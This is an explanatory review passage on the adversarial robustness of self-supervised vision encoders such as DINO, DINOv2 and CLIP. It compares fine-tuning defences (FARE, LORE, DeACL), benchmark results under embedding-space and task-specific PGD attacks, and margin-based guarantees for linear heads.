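Schlarmann and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because it constrains an embedding's length as well as its direction. TeCoA, an earlier method for CLIP, used cosines between the embeddings of images and of ImageNet class names. Multiplying each image's embedding by a different positive number would leave TeCoA's loss unchanged, but a language model that receives the embeddings without normalising them could respond differently. Training against a fixed list of class names can also distort the embeddings of things not on the list.

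Keeping the Euclidean distance small also limits changes in cosine similarity. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the cosine similarity between an image embedding and any caption embedding changes by at most twice the distance the image embedding has moved, divided by its original length. If fine-tuning moves a clean embedding by 10% of its length, its cosine similarity to any caption embedding changes by at most 0.2.

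### LORE and the limit on clean drift

In practice, FARE does not reduce its loss to zero, and the clean embeddings drift away from the originals. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that CLIP's clean accuracy dropped sharply early in FARE training when the budget was 8/255 or 10/255. An obvious remedy is to add a penalty on clean drift with a fixed weight. They tried this, but the penalty bought clean accuracy at a high price in robustness. Their own method sets a limit on the drift instead:

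minimise the average of max over δ of ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖₂²

subject to ‖ f(x) − f₀(x) ‖₂² ≤ ρ · ‖ f₀(x) ‖₂² for almost every image x

The objective is FARE's loss. The constraint applies only to clean images, and ρ limits how far their embeddings can move. Khodabandeh and colleagues used ρ = 0.05 for the small DINOv2 and 0.1 for the base version. Because these limits apply to squared lengths, they allow a clean embedding to move by up to 22% and 32% of its length, respectively, or to turn by up to 13 and 18 degrees.

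LORE enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constraint that rises while an image exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. A second, much smaller network computes this weight, λ(x), from the original embedding f₀(x), so different images can have different weights. The encoder's loss for one image is then

‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖₂² + λ(x) · ( ‖ f(x) − f₀(x) ‖₂² − ρ · ‖ f₀(x) ‖₂² )

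This example shows one training step for the small DINOv2 with a budget of 8/255. The distances and the multiplier are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

1. The frozen encoder computes f₀(x) for every image in the batch. Suppose that one embedding has a squared length of 100. With ρ = 0.05, its permitted squared drift is 5.
2. PGD takes ten steps of 2/255 to find a perturbation δ that moves the current encoder's embedding as far as possible from f₀(x). Suppose that it reaches a squared distance of 40.
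3. The current encoder processes the clean image, and its embedding turns out to have a squared drift of 8, which is 3 over the limit. If the small network gives λ(x) = 2, the loss for this image is 40 + 2 × 3 = 46.
4. The optimiser updates the encoder to lower the average loss over the batch. It does this five times with the same δ, computing the embeddings and the loss afresh each time.
5. The optimiser updates the small network once. The update pushes λ(x) up for images that exceed the limit and down for those that do not.

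Reusing δ saves time, but the later updates in step 4 train against a perturbation that PGD found for slightly older weights, so a fresh attack might do more damage. Khodabandeh and colleagues nevertheless found that several encoder updates per multiplier update gave better clean and robust accuracy than one.

The limit affects the encoder only through the multiplier λ(x), because ρ · ‖f₀(x)‖₂² does not depend on the encoder's weights and so disappears from the gradient in step 4. The gradient therefore pulls the encoder towards its original clean embedding even when the drift is within the limit, but the pull weakens as λ(x) falls.

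A single multiplier shared by all images would limit only the average drift, so a few images could move a long way if most moved little. The small network brings the method closer to a limit on every image, but it cannot guarantee one because it produces all the weights from one set of parameters. In the experiments, the drift of most clean images settled below the limit. Khodabandeh and colleagues also trained DINOv2 with FARE for comparison. With a training budget of 8/255, the small version of DINOv2 had a clean ImageNet accuracy of 75.1% under LORE and 55.1% under FARE.

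The constraint only rules out some encoders, so it cannot improve the best possible value of the robust objective. Khodabandeh and colleagues attribute LORE's gains in robustness to more stable training that avoids poor solutions. LORE minimises the distance between the embeddings of attacked images and f₀(x) but sets no limit on it, so the distance can remain large for some images even if every clean embedding satisfies the constraint.

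### Tokens, budgets and heads

DeACL, FARE and LORE each compare one vector per image. In a vision transformer, their losses therefore have no separate term for the patch tokens, which segmentation and depth heads depend on. Training may still make patch tokens harder for an attack to move, because the same layers produce all the tokens. A developer could protect patch tokens directly by adding their distances to the loss.

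The training budgets also differ. RoCL, AdvCL and DeACL used 8/255, FARE used 2/255 or 4/255, and Khodabandeh and colleagues trained versions of LORE with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. All of these are ℓ∞ budgets, so the losses do not directly constrain how the encoder responds to larger perturbations or visible patches.

Training targets the worst perturbation within the budget for each image, but averages the result over images. The average can therefore be low even when some images' embeddings are still easy to move. Training also only estimates the worst case for each image, using five or ten steps of PGD.

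If the estimate were exact, it would also be an upper bound on how far a task-specific attack with the same budget could move the embedding. But the losses in DeACL, FARE and LORE give movements of the same size equal weight in every direction, without accounting for which ones would change a head's prediction.

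## The benchmark in which the defence stopped only one attack

Until 2024, researchers judged robust self-supervised encoders almost entirely by how well a linear head could classify attacked images. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether the protection extended to segmentation and depth estimation. They fine-tuned a public DINO encoder with DeACL, then a leading defence, and attacked it on all three tasks, both through the task head and through the embedding alone. Fine-tuning with DeACL made the encoder much harder to attack through its embedding, but attacks that used the head still reduced most scores almost to zero.

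### Encoders, heads and datasets

The benchmark needed encoders that work for all three tasks. Kowalczuk and colleagues first tried SimCLR and SimSiam, a related method that trains without non-matching images, but neither gave good segmentation or depth estimates. They then chose the base-size DINO with 16-pixel patches (ViT-B/16) and the small and base versions of DINOv2. They used DeACL to fine-tune only DINO and tested both DINOv2 encoders undefended.

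They froze each encoder and trained a separate linear head for each dataset:

- For classification, the datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (tiny images in 100 classes) and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes). Fan and colleagues had tested AdvCL on the same three.
- For segmentation, the heads used the patch tokens, and the datasets were ADE20k, Cityscapes and PascalVOC.
- For depth, the head received each patch token joined to the CLS token, and the dataset was NYUv2.

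Both types of attack had a budget of 8/255 and took 20 steps. On depth, the task-specific attack maximised the head's training loss, whose main part is

L = √( mean(g²) − 0.85 · (mean g)² )

where g is the logarithm of the predicted depth minus the logarithm of the true depth, and both means run over the pixels. A second part, with half the weight, penalises errors that change abruptly from one pixel to the next. If every prediction is too large by the same factor, so that g = c everywhere, L is only 0.39c. If half the pixels err by +c and half by −c, L is c. The attack therefore favours uneven errors, although the benchmark scores depth by RMSE, which also counts uniform ones. An attack on RMSE itself might have done more harm.

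For the defence, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned DINO on ImageNet for 100 epochs with a training perturbation budget of 4/255. At 128 images per batch, this is about a million updates.

### The scores before and after DeACL

The table shows how DeACL changed the scores of DINO ViT-B/16. In each cell, the first number is the undefended encoder's score and the second is its score after fine-tuning. Higher is better except in the last row.

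| Dataset and measure | Clean | Embedding-space attack | Task-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.00 → 0.03 |
| STL-10, accuracy | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.83 | 0.00 → 0.23 |
| ADE20k, mIoU | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.31 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
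| PascalVOC, mIoU | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.06 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| NYUv2, depth RMSE | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

On CIFAR-10, the defended encoder kept 80% of its clean accuracy under the embedding-space attack. When the attack maximised the head's error instead, accuracy fell to 2%, below the 10% that random guessing would give. Both attacks used the same budget, number of steps and step size.

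Segmentation followed the same pattern, although protection against the embedding-space attack varied more between datasets. The defended encoder kept 86% of its clean mIoU on Cityscapes but just under 60% on ADE20k and PascalVOC. Kowalczuk and colleagues do not specify whether they applied DeACL's loss to the CLS token, the patch tokens or both. If they used only the CLS token, the patch tokens gained their protection as a side effect.

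In depth estimation, the embedding-space attack raised the undefended encoder's RMSE by 0.67 and the defended encoder's by 0.24, so DeACL prevented almost two thirds of the increase. The task-specific attack raised RMSE by 1.18 before fine-tuning and by 1.03 after it, a reduction of only 13%.

The embedding-space attack was also weaker on depth before any defence was applied. On the base DINOv2, it raised RMSE from 0.46 to 1.29, while the task-specific attack raised it to 2.74, possibly because the embedding-space attack targeted only the patch tokens and the depth head also used the CLS token.

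DINOv2 was otherwise no safer than DINO. Both of its versions scored 0.00 on all three classification datasets under the task-specific attack, and neither exceeded 0.01 mIoU in segmentation. The embedding-space attack left the base version with 20% accuracy on STL-10. In every other classification test on an undefended encoder, that attack reduced accuracy to 6% or less.

The defence also made clean performance worse. Classification accuracy fell by one to four percentage points, mIoU on Cityscapes fell by a fifth, and depth error rose by 11%. Kowalczuk and colleagues write in their abstract that adversarial fine-tuning significantly degrades both clean and robust performance on tasks other than classification. Their tables support the claim about clean performance but not the one about robust performance. The only robust score that fell after fine-tuning was the mIoU on Cityscapes under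 SegPGD. The others stayed the same or improved, although most of the improvements under task-specific attacks were tiny.

### How robustness changed during fine-tuning

Kowalczuk and colleagues also measured clean and robust performance during fine-tuning. Robustness to the embedding-space attack rose noticeably in about the first 10 epochs and then levelled off. Clean performance fell over the same period and then stayed fairly steady. Scores under task-specific attacks barely changed, except on STL-10, where accuracy rose during the first 20 epochs.

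The early changes coincided with the warm-up of the learning rate, which rose for 10 epochs and then declined gradually. Kowalczuk and colleagues concluded that DeACL has most of its effect early and that continuing to 100 epochs brings little or no benefit. Longer training probably would not have prevented the defence's failure, because the curves stayed nearly flat after the warm-up, with about 900,000 updates barely improving the encoder's resistance to task-specific attacks.

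### The authors' explanation and the STL-10 exception

These results contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who developed DeACL. Their encoder classified 54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 20 steps of task-specific PGD at 8/255, and 45% under AutoAttack. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured 2% with the same defence, test dataset and attack budget.

Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the data. Zhang and colleagues trained, fine-tuned and tested their encoder on CIFAR-10, while the DINO encoder was trained and fine-tuned on ImageNet, then tested on other datasets. The STL-10 result supports this explanation, because STL-10's labelled images come from ImageNet and it was the only classification dataset on which the defended encoder kept more than 3% accuracy under the task-specific attack. The number or choice of classes cannot explain the difference, because STL-10 and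 CIFAR-10 each have ten classes and share nine.

But the mismatch in data doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because fine-tuning on ImageNet protected CIFAR-10 images well against the embedding-space attack and not against the task-specific one. Closer-matching data may have narrowed the gap between the attacks on STL-10, but most of it remained, with 23% accuracy under the task-specific attack and 83% under the embedding-space attack.

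STL-10 also differs from CIFAR-10 in ways unrelated to ImageNet. Its photographs are 96 pixels wide instead of 32, so they contain more detail, and the defended encoder classified them more accurately before any attack. If the correct class led by a wider margin on these images, an attack would have had to change the class scores more to cause an error. The benchmark doesn't test the encoder on ImageNet classification, which would have separated these possibilities better because the fine-tuning and test images would have come from the same dataset.

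Data is also only one of several differences between the two experiments:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Kowalczuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
| Original training | SimCLR on CIFAR-10 | DINO on ImageNet |
| Fine-tuning images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| Training budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Test budget | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | None |
| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 80% | 91% |
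| Accuracy under task-specific PGD | 54% | 2% |

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at each update, which discourages overfitting. Zhang and colleagues found that reducing it from 0.0005 to 0.000001 cut DeACL's accuracy under PGD from 54% to 40%. A loss of that size could have contributed to the poor result on DINO, but it is too small to explain a fall to 2% if vision transformers respond to weight decay as ResNet-18 does.

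The original training method is a less likely cause. Zhang and colleagues also applied DeACL to an encoder trained with BYOL, which, like DINO, trains a student network to match a slowly changing teacher. That encoder kept 52% accuracy under PGD, almost as much as the one trained with SimCLR. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of the transformer architecture, because all the main results come from ResNet-18.

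### The proposed remedy

Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest training the encoder against several kinds of attack at once. The idea is based on multi-perturbation training, which is used to make supervised classifiers resist perturbations measured in different norms. For a self-supervised encoder, they propose continuing to train on embedding-space attacks and possibly adding robust tuning for each intended task. They did not test either proposal.

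The comparison with norms is loose, because all the attacks in the benchmark used the same ℓ∞ budget and differed only in the loss they maximised. The equivalent remedy would combine several losses rather than several norms, which is the second part of the proposal. This would remove much of DeACL's appeal, because it requires labelled images and a head for each task. It also would not guarantee robustness on tasks that the developer did not anticipate.

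The remedy of adding task-specific attacks also does not follow from Kowalczuk and colleagues' explanation of the results. If the mismatch in data were the main cause, the natural response would be to keep DeACL's loss and fine-tune on images closer to those of the intended task. Adding attacks makes more sense if the loss is at fault. Their evidence bears on both possibilities, but they present no experiment that changes the data while holding the loss fixed, or the reverse.

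### What the design leaves open

The conclusion that defences for self-supervised encoders work against only one type of attack rests on one defence applied to one encoder, DINO ViT-B/16. Çağatan and colleagues found that replacing a ResNet with a vision transformer made undefended DINO more robust but made MoCo v3 less so. The effect of an architecture therefore depends on how the encoder was trained, and a result for DINO ViT-B/16 can't be assumed to hold for other self-supervised encoders.

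Another limitation is that fine-tuning used a perturbation budget of 4/255, while the test used 8/255. However, the embedding-space attack also used 8/255, so this mismatch alone does not explain why the two attacks had such different effects. The benchmark does not include a test of the defended encoder at 4/255 or a version trained at 8/255.

It is also unclear how Kowalczuk and colleagues produced the attacked images for fine-tuning. They write in two places that DeACL makes these images by attacking the original, pretrained encoder. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the attack targets the student, so it adapts as the student's weights change. If the attacks targeted the frozen original, they would keep exploiting the weaknesses of a network that no longer matches the student, and the student could learn to resist them while remaining vulnerable to attacks on its own weights.

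The defended DINO kept 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the embedding-space attack. An encoder trained only on attacks against another network would probably have failed when this attack targeted it directly. This suggests that Kowalczuk and colleagues followed the original method but described it inaccurately, provided that they ran the test attack on the fine-tuned encoder, as their definitions imply. Their printed loss formula does not specify which encoder the attack used, but their released code should show what they ran.

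The tables give task scores but not how far each attack moved the embeddings. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the task-specific attack succeeded through small movements in harmful directions or found large movements that the embedding-space attack had missed. The second explanation is plausible because 20 steps of PGD from one random start may not find the largest movement within the budget.

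The heads may also have affected the result. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained the classification heads with a learning rate of 0.5 using Adam, an optimiser whose steps are roughly the size of the learning rate regardless of the gradient's size. Such large steps could leave the heads with large weights in directions that hardly matter for clean images but that an attacker can use. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the segmentation heads used a learning rate of 0.0001 and also failed.

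*Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* shows that the choice of head and attack can affect measured robustness. Under PGD at 1/255, the largest DINOv2 encoder was 12.1% accurate and a MoCo encoder 6.0%. Under AutoAttack with the same budget, DINOv2 scored 3.3% and MoCo 3.9%, which reversed their order. Removing a batch-normalisation layer from the classifier then raised MoCo to 6.3% and lowered DINOv2 to 3.1%. Differences of a few percentage points between encoders therefore mean little when they come from one attack and one type of head. The gap between 73% and 2% in the DeACL benchmark is far larger than any of these changes.

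### Later tests of DINO and DINOv2

Undefended encoders are vulnerable even at smaller budgets. In work published in 2026, Belousov and colleagues attacked the small DINOv2 with a budget of only 3/255 but allowed 50 steps. Task-specific PGD reduced accuracy on PascalVOC from 94.9% to zero and mIoU from 79.3% to 10.5%. It raised depth RMSE on NYUv2 from 0.55 to 6.41, whereas Kowalczuk and colleagues had raised it to only 2.60 on the same encoder with more than twice the budget. The two depth results are not strictly comparable because Belousov and colleagues used a different head, but their attack also maximised RMSE directly. Their result fits the suspicion that the earlier benchmark understated how much an attacker could damage depth estimates.

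Belousov and colleagues studied image filtering rather than adversarial training, which they regard as incompatible with systems that depend on a frozen encoder. They did not test an adversarially fine-tuned DINOv2.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They fine-tuned DINO ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a training budget of 4/255, as Kowalczuk and colleagues had done, but used FARE instead of DeACL. In one test, they used each encoder to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and moved the embedding of each pornographic image towards those of 16 harmless ones, without access to the labelled collection. The undefended DINO detected 12.7% of the attacked images, and the fine-tuned one detected 67.1%.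 This agrees with the benchmark's finding that training at 4/255 can protect DINO against an embedding-space attack at 8/255.

Their other main test, on the NIGHTS dataset, produced a very different result from the benchmark's. Each example has a reference image and two alternatives, and the task is to choose the alternative that people judged more similar to the reference. The model needs no trained head because it chooses the image whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to that of the reference. Croce and colleagues perturbed the reference image with a 100-step task-specific attack designed to maximise the cross-entropy of the choice. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 1.1% for undefended DINO and from 90.9% to 72.2% for the fine-tuned encoder.

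The protection was much weaker on BAPPS, a similar task that uses patches only 64 pixels wide. Under attack, the fine-tuned encoder's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 23.7%, while the undefended one scored 0.1%. As with CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the encoder was more robust on the larger images, where its clean accuracy was also higher.

Fine-tuning DINO in embedding space can therefore make it substantially resistant to an attack that targets a task's own error, even when the test images do not come from ImageNet. But Croce and colleagues ran the task-specific attack at 4/255, half the benchmark's budget, and used a different training loss and a task with only two possible answers. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap between 72% and 2%, so the experiment does not overturn the benchmark.

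## Why small changes in the embedding can still change the answer

Robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if no allowed perturbation makes the head predict a wrong class. A task-specific attack searches for such a perturbation. A perfect one would always find the perturbation that raises a wrong class's score furthest above the correct class's score, so accuracy under it would equal robust accuracy. An embedding-space attack with the same budget is limited to the same perturbations, so the perfect task-specific attack would also break every image that the embedding-space attack breaks. Accuracy under an embedding-space attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

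The DINO results, 73% under one attack and 2% under the other, are in the order we would expect from this argument, so only the size of the gap needs explaining. Real attacks search imperfectly, so the order can reverse, as it did when the patch-token attack harmed DINOv2's segmentation more than the segmentation attack did.

Cross-entropy is also not quite the right objective when there are more than two classes. An image is classified correctly if its correct class has a probability of 0.40 and two rivals have 0.30 each. If the correct class instead has 0.45 and one rival has 0.50, the image is misclassified, yet its cross-entropy is lower. A loss based on the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival avoids this problem.

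### How far an embedding can safely move

Besides an accuracy, an embedding-space attack yields a distance: how far it moved the embedding. For a linear head, that distance can lead to a guarantee. Let w_k be the row of W that produces the score of class k. The margin of the correct class y over a rival k is

m_k = z_y − z_k = (w_y − w_k) · e + b_y − b_k

If an attack moves the embedding from e to e + d, the biases stay the same and the margin changes by (w_y − w_k) · d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most ‖w_y − w_k‖ · ‖d‖, and it reaches that maximum only when d is parallel to w_y − w_k. If no allowed perturbation can move the embedding by more than r, the answer is therefore safe whenever

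r < m_k / ‖w_y − w_k‖ for every rival k

The right-hand side is the distance from the embedding to the boundary where classes y and k have equal scores. If the correct class leads by 2 and ‖w_y − w_k‖ is 4, the embedding can move any distance less than 0.5 in any direction without class k overtaking class y. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved this condition in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*.

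Doubling all of a head's weights and biases doubles both the margin and ‖w_y − w_k‖, so the safe distance stays the same. But adding weight in directions that clean images hardly use makes w_y − w_k longer while leaving the clean margins almost unchanged, so the safe distance shrinks. If the unused part of w_y − w_k is three times as long as the useful part and at right angles to it, the total length is √10, or about 3.2, times that of the useful part alone, and the safe distance shrinks by more than two thirds. Heads trained with very large steps, as in the DINO benchmark, could have this weakness.

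Embedding-space training rarely keeps every image's embedding within its safe distance, which is how far it can move in any direction without changing the predicted class. The training usually takes place before the head exists, so it cannot take the margins into account, and an image whose class barely leads has almost no safe distance. The training also minimises an average, which can be low even when a few embeddings move too far. Suppose ten images each have a safe distance of 1. With one encoder, an attack moves nine of the embeddings by 0.5 and the tenth by 2, for a mean squared distance of 0.625. With another, it moves all ten by 0.9, for a mean squared distance of 0.81. A squared-distance loss such as FARE's is lower for the first encoder, although only the second keeps every embedding within its safe distance.

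### The shape of the reachable embeddings

The guarantee assumes the worst, namely that an attack can move the embedding by the full distance r straight towards the nearest boundary. Whether it can do so depends on the encoder. For small perturbations, an encoder behaves roughly like a linear map, and under an ℓ2 budget the embeddings that an attack can reach then form an ellipsoid around the clean one. (An ℓ∞ budget gives a shape with flat faces, but the argument is the same.)

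In a two-dimensional example, the reachable embeddings fill an ellipse with half-axes of 3 and 0.8. The only rival class is k, and w_y − w_k has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with the long axis, so its cosine with the short axis is 0.954. The margin is 0.6.

The embedding-space attack goes to one end of the long axis, because no other reachable point is further away. Only the part of this movement along the head's direction affects the margin, and that part is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. At one end of the axis the margin falls by 0.9 and at the other it rises by as much, so assume that the attack ends up on the harmful side. The task-specific attack goes to the point of the ellipse that lies furthest along the head's direction, which cuts the margin by

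√( (3 × 0.3)² + (0.8 × 0.954)² ) = 1.18

Both cuts exceed 0.6, so both attacks succeed. Now suppose a defence shortens the long half-axis to 1 and leaves the short one unchanged.

| | Long half-axis of 3 | Long half-axis of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space attack: distance moved | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Embedding-space attack: cut in margin | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Task-specific attack: distance moved | 2.35 | 0.83 |
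| Task-specific attack: cut in margin | 1.18 | 0.82 |

The embedding-space attack now fails, but the task-specific attack still succeeds even though it moves the embedding less. The encoder would be safe for every head direction only if both half-axes were below 0.6.

A loss based on the furthest reachable embedding mainly shortens the longest axis. Shortening the short half-axis from 0.8 to 0.5 would protect this head, because the task-specific attack could then cut the margin by only 0.56. But the furthest point would still be at a distance of 1, so the loss would not change. In practice PGD does not always find the furthest point, so training may also shorten the other axes, to a lesser extent.

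The gap between the attacks can be much larger in high dimensions. Suppose an attack could move the 768-number CLS token of the base-size DINO equally far in every direction. An embedding-space attack would then have no preferred direction, and typically only about 1/√768, or 4%, of its movement would lie along any given head direction, whereas a task-specific attack could use all of it. With several rival classes, the embedding-space attack would have more chances of crossing a boundary, but each would still be small. No real encoder is this uniform, but the calculation shows that a defence that evens out an encoder's sensitivity without reducing it enough could stop the embedding-space attack and hardly affect the task-specific one.

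### What a cosine loss leaves free

DeACL, the defence in the DINO benchmark, penalises the angle between embeddings. For two embeddings of the same length, the distance between them is

‖e′ − e‖ = ‖e‖ · √( 2 · (1 − cos) )

A cosine similarity of 0.99 still allows the embedding to move by 14% of its length, and 0.95 allows 32%. If the embedding can't move that far without changing the answer, accuracy can halve even when cosine similarity is high.

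Pulfer and colleagues noticed that all embeddings from some encoders share a large common component, which makes cosines even less informative. Suppose every embedding has a shared component of length 10 and an individual component of length 1 at right angles to it. An attack that reverses the individual component destroys what distinguishes the image, yet the cosine falls only from 1 to 99/101, or about 0.98. Centring the embeddings to remove the shared component hardly changed their attack on DINOv2, so the effect may be small there, but they did not test an encoder fine-tuned with DeACL.

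A cosine loss also ignores the embedding's length. Stretching or shrinking the embedding can change the order of the classes only if the head has biases. For example, if the correct class scores 2 with no bias and another class scores 1 plus a bias of 0.8, halving the embedding's length changes the scores to 1.0 and 1.3, so the wrong class now scores higher. Depth estimation is more exposed because its head outputs a number that changes directly with the embedding's length.

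This freedom could also have made the defended DINO look stronger than it was. Kowalczuk and colleagues used an embedding-space attack that maximised Euclidean distance, which an attack can increase just by stretching the embedding. If theirs did, it used part of its budget on changes that rarely affect a classifier.

### What a loss on the CLS token leaves free

A loss on the CLS token constrains the patch tokens only indirectly, because attention updates the CLS token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. If an attack shifts two equally weighted patch tokens by the same amount in opposite directions, and the attention weights stay the same, then neither the average nor the CLS token changes. A segmentation head could still give both patches the wrong class.

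Some evidence suggests that leaving patch tokens out of a defence's training loss may do little harm in some tasks. Schlarmann and colleagues computed FARE's loss on CLIP's CLS token alone, although the language models they wanted to protect receive all of its tokens. This worked well in early experiments, and adding the other tokens to the loss increased memory use and computation without improving the results. These language models combine many tokens into one answer, so errors in a few patches may not matter. In segmentation each of those errors counts, and testing CLS-only training on captioning and question answering cannot rule them out.

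### A bound on the loss, and how tight it is

The margin guarantee covers only classification. Nern and colleagues also proved a bound that applies to other tasks, including regression. For any set of images,

average rise in loss under attack ≤ C · L(W) · average of max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂

C is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the head's output, and L(W) measures the size of the head's weights. With cross-entropy, C is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest row of W. The last factor, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score, is the farthest an attack can move an image's embedding, averaged over the images. Computing it requires no labels or head, so a developer could measure it before choosing a task.

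The result requires a frozen encoder and a linear head, but the encoder can be trained in any way. To extend the result from a fixed set of images to new ones, Nern and colleagues also assume that the images are independent samples and that the loss has an upper limit.

They tested both results on two convolutional encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained with labels, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They trained linear heads for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). They attacked with 20-step PGD, using a budget of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

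| Encoder | Task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Images that meet the guarantee (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84 | 56.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 26.3 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92 | 16 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
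| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 |

Every image that met the guarantee's condition withstood the task-specific attack. This does not certify that these images are robust, because Nern and colleagues estimated the largest movement of the embedding with PGD, and a stronger attack might have moved it further. The condition was also very conservative. On CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 encoder withstood the attack on 42.2% of images, but only 13.4% met it. The bound on the loss was similarly loose. In the same test, the rise in loss after division by C and L(W) was 0.08, against a limit of 0.98.

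The ImageNet encoder's sensitivity score was 1.27 on ImageNet and 15.7 on CIFAR-10. Nern and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in data, which is consistent with Kowalczuk and colleagues' explanation for DINO. But a further experiment shows that robustness depends on more than how far the embedding moves. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and Nern and colleagues enlarged them to 256 in the main test. When they enlarged them to only 128, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, while the sensitivity score fell by just a fifth, from 15.7 to 12.7. Almost no images met the guarantee at either size. One possible explanation is that the attack moved the embedding less mainly in the directions that the head uses, but the experiment did not measure directions.

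Nern and colleagues also found that penalising large weights in the head reduced the damage. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the penalty roughly halved the length of the longest row of W and cut the rise in cross-entropy from 0.74 to 0.46. However, they report only the loss for this experiment, and scaling down a whole head lowers the rise in loss without correcting any answers. The result therefore does not show that the penalty prevented errors.

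Results were more encouraging in a small regression test, where Nern and colleagues trained a network to estimate the orientation of simple shapes, then froze it and trained heads to estimate other properties. Adversarial training cut the sensitivity score under an ℓ∞ attack from 23.8 to 2.3. For a head that estimated horizontal position, it cut the rise in error, relative to the size of the head's weights, from 2.02 to 0.02. In this test, stability learned on one task carried over to another, but the images were far simpler than those used for depth estimation.

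All these results are for frozen encoders. When Nern and colleagues retrained every weight of the CIFAR-100 encoder for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. Retraining the ImageNet encoder for the same task raised robust accuracy from 16% to 38%. A score measured before such retraining is therefore a poor guide to robustness afterwards.

### Patterns that matter to one objective and not another

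The head's training may explain why its direction would coincide with directions in which the embedding moves easily. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that images contain patterns that predict the class very well but that tiny perturbations can change. They called these patterns, which people cannot make sense of, non-robust features. A head trained on clean images would probably use them because they improve its accuracy, and its weights would then point partly in directions that an attacker can exploit.

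Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how real such features are. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10. One kept only the patterns that an adversarially trained classifier uses, and the other kept only those that an ordinary classifier uses, which look like noise to people. They then trained encoders on each version using supervised learning, SimCLR, MAE and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They trained linear heads on these encoders and compared the accuracy with that of encoders trained on natural images.

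Every method kept at least 79% of its usual accuracy with the robust patterns, but with the non-robust ones SimCLR kept 43% and the worst method 31%. For supervised networks, Li and colleagues cite a figure of 82% from Ilyas and colleagues, but this is the accuracy itself, not a share of the usual accuracy. In the reverse experiment, a SimCLR encoder trained on non-robust patterns from another contrastive encoder reached 60% accuracy, while a supervised network trained on them reached 19% and MAE 10%, which is no better than guessing. From these results, Li and colleagues concluded that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts specific to a training method and carry little general information about images.

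This finding comes from comparing networks trained in different ways, whereas both attacks in the DINO benchmark targeted the same encoder. A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues is more relevant. They attacked an undefended contrastive encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with a series of objectives, each closer to the classification error than the last.

| What the attack maximised | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
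| No attack | 78.5 |
| Contrastive loss, with projector and random distortions | 70.3 |
| Contrastive loss on the encoder's output | 59.8 |
| Distance between clean and attacked embeddings | 33.2 |
| Cross-entropy of the classifier | 0.8 |

Embedding-space and task-specific attacks can differ greatly in their effect even on an undefended encoder. On undefended DINO the difference almost vanished, because the embedding-space attack alone was enough to ruin the classifier. Adversarial fine-tuning may have revealed a difference between the attacks that already existed.

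How much harm an attack does to an undefended encoder is evidently a poor guide to how useful it is in training. The table shows that attacks on a contrastive loss do little harm, yet RoCL trained against such attacks and did much better under a task-specific attack than a version trained against cosine distance.

Li and colleagues also tested whether better images could replace attacks in training. They trained encoders in the ordinary way on images containing only robust patterns, then ran AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 0.2% for SimCLR, 2.7% for MAE and 3.5% for a supervised network, so the choice of training images was not enough by itself to make the encoders robust.

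### Measurements in real encoders

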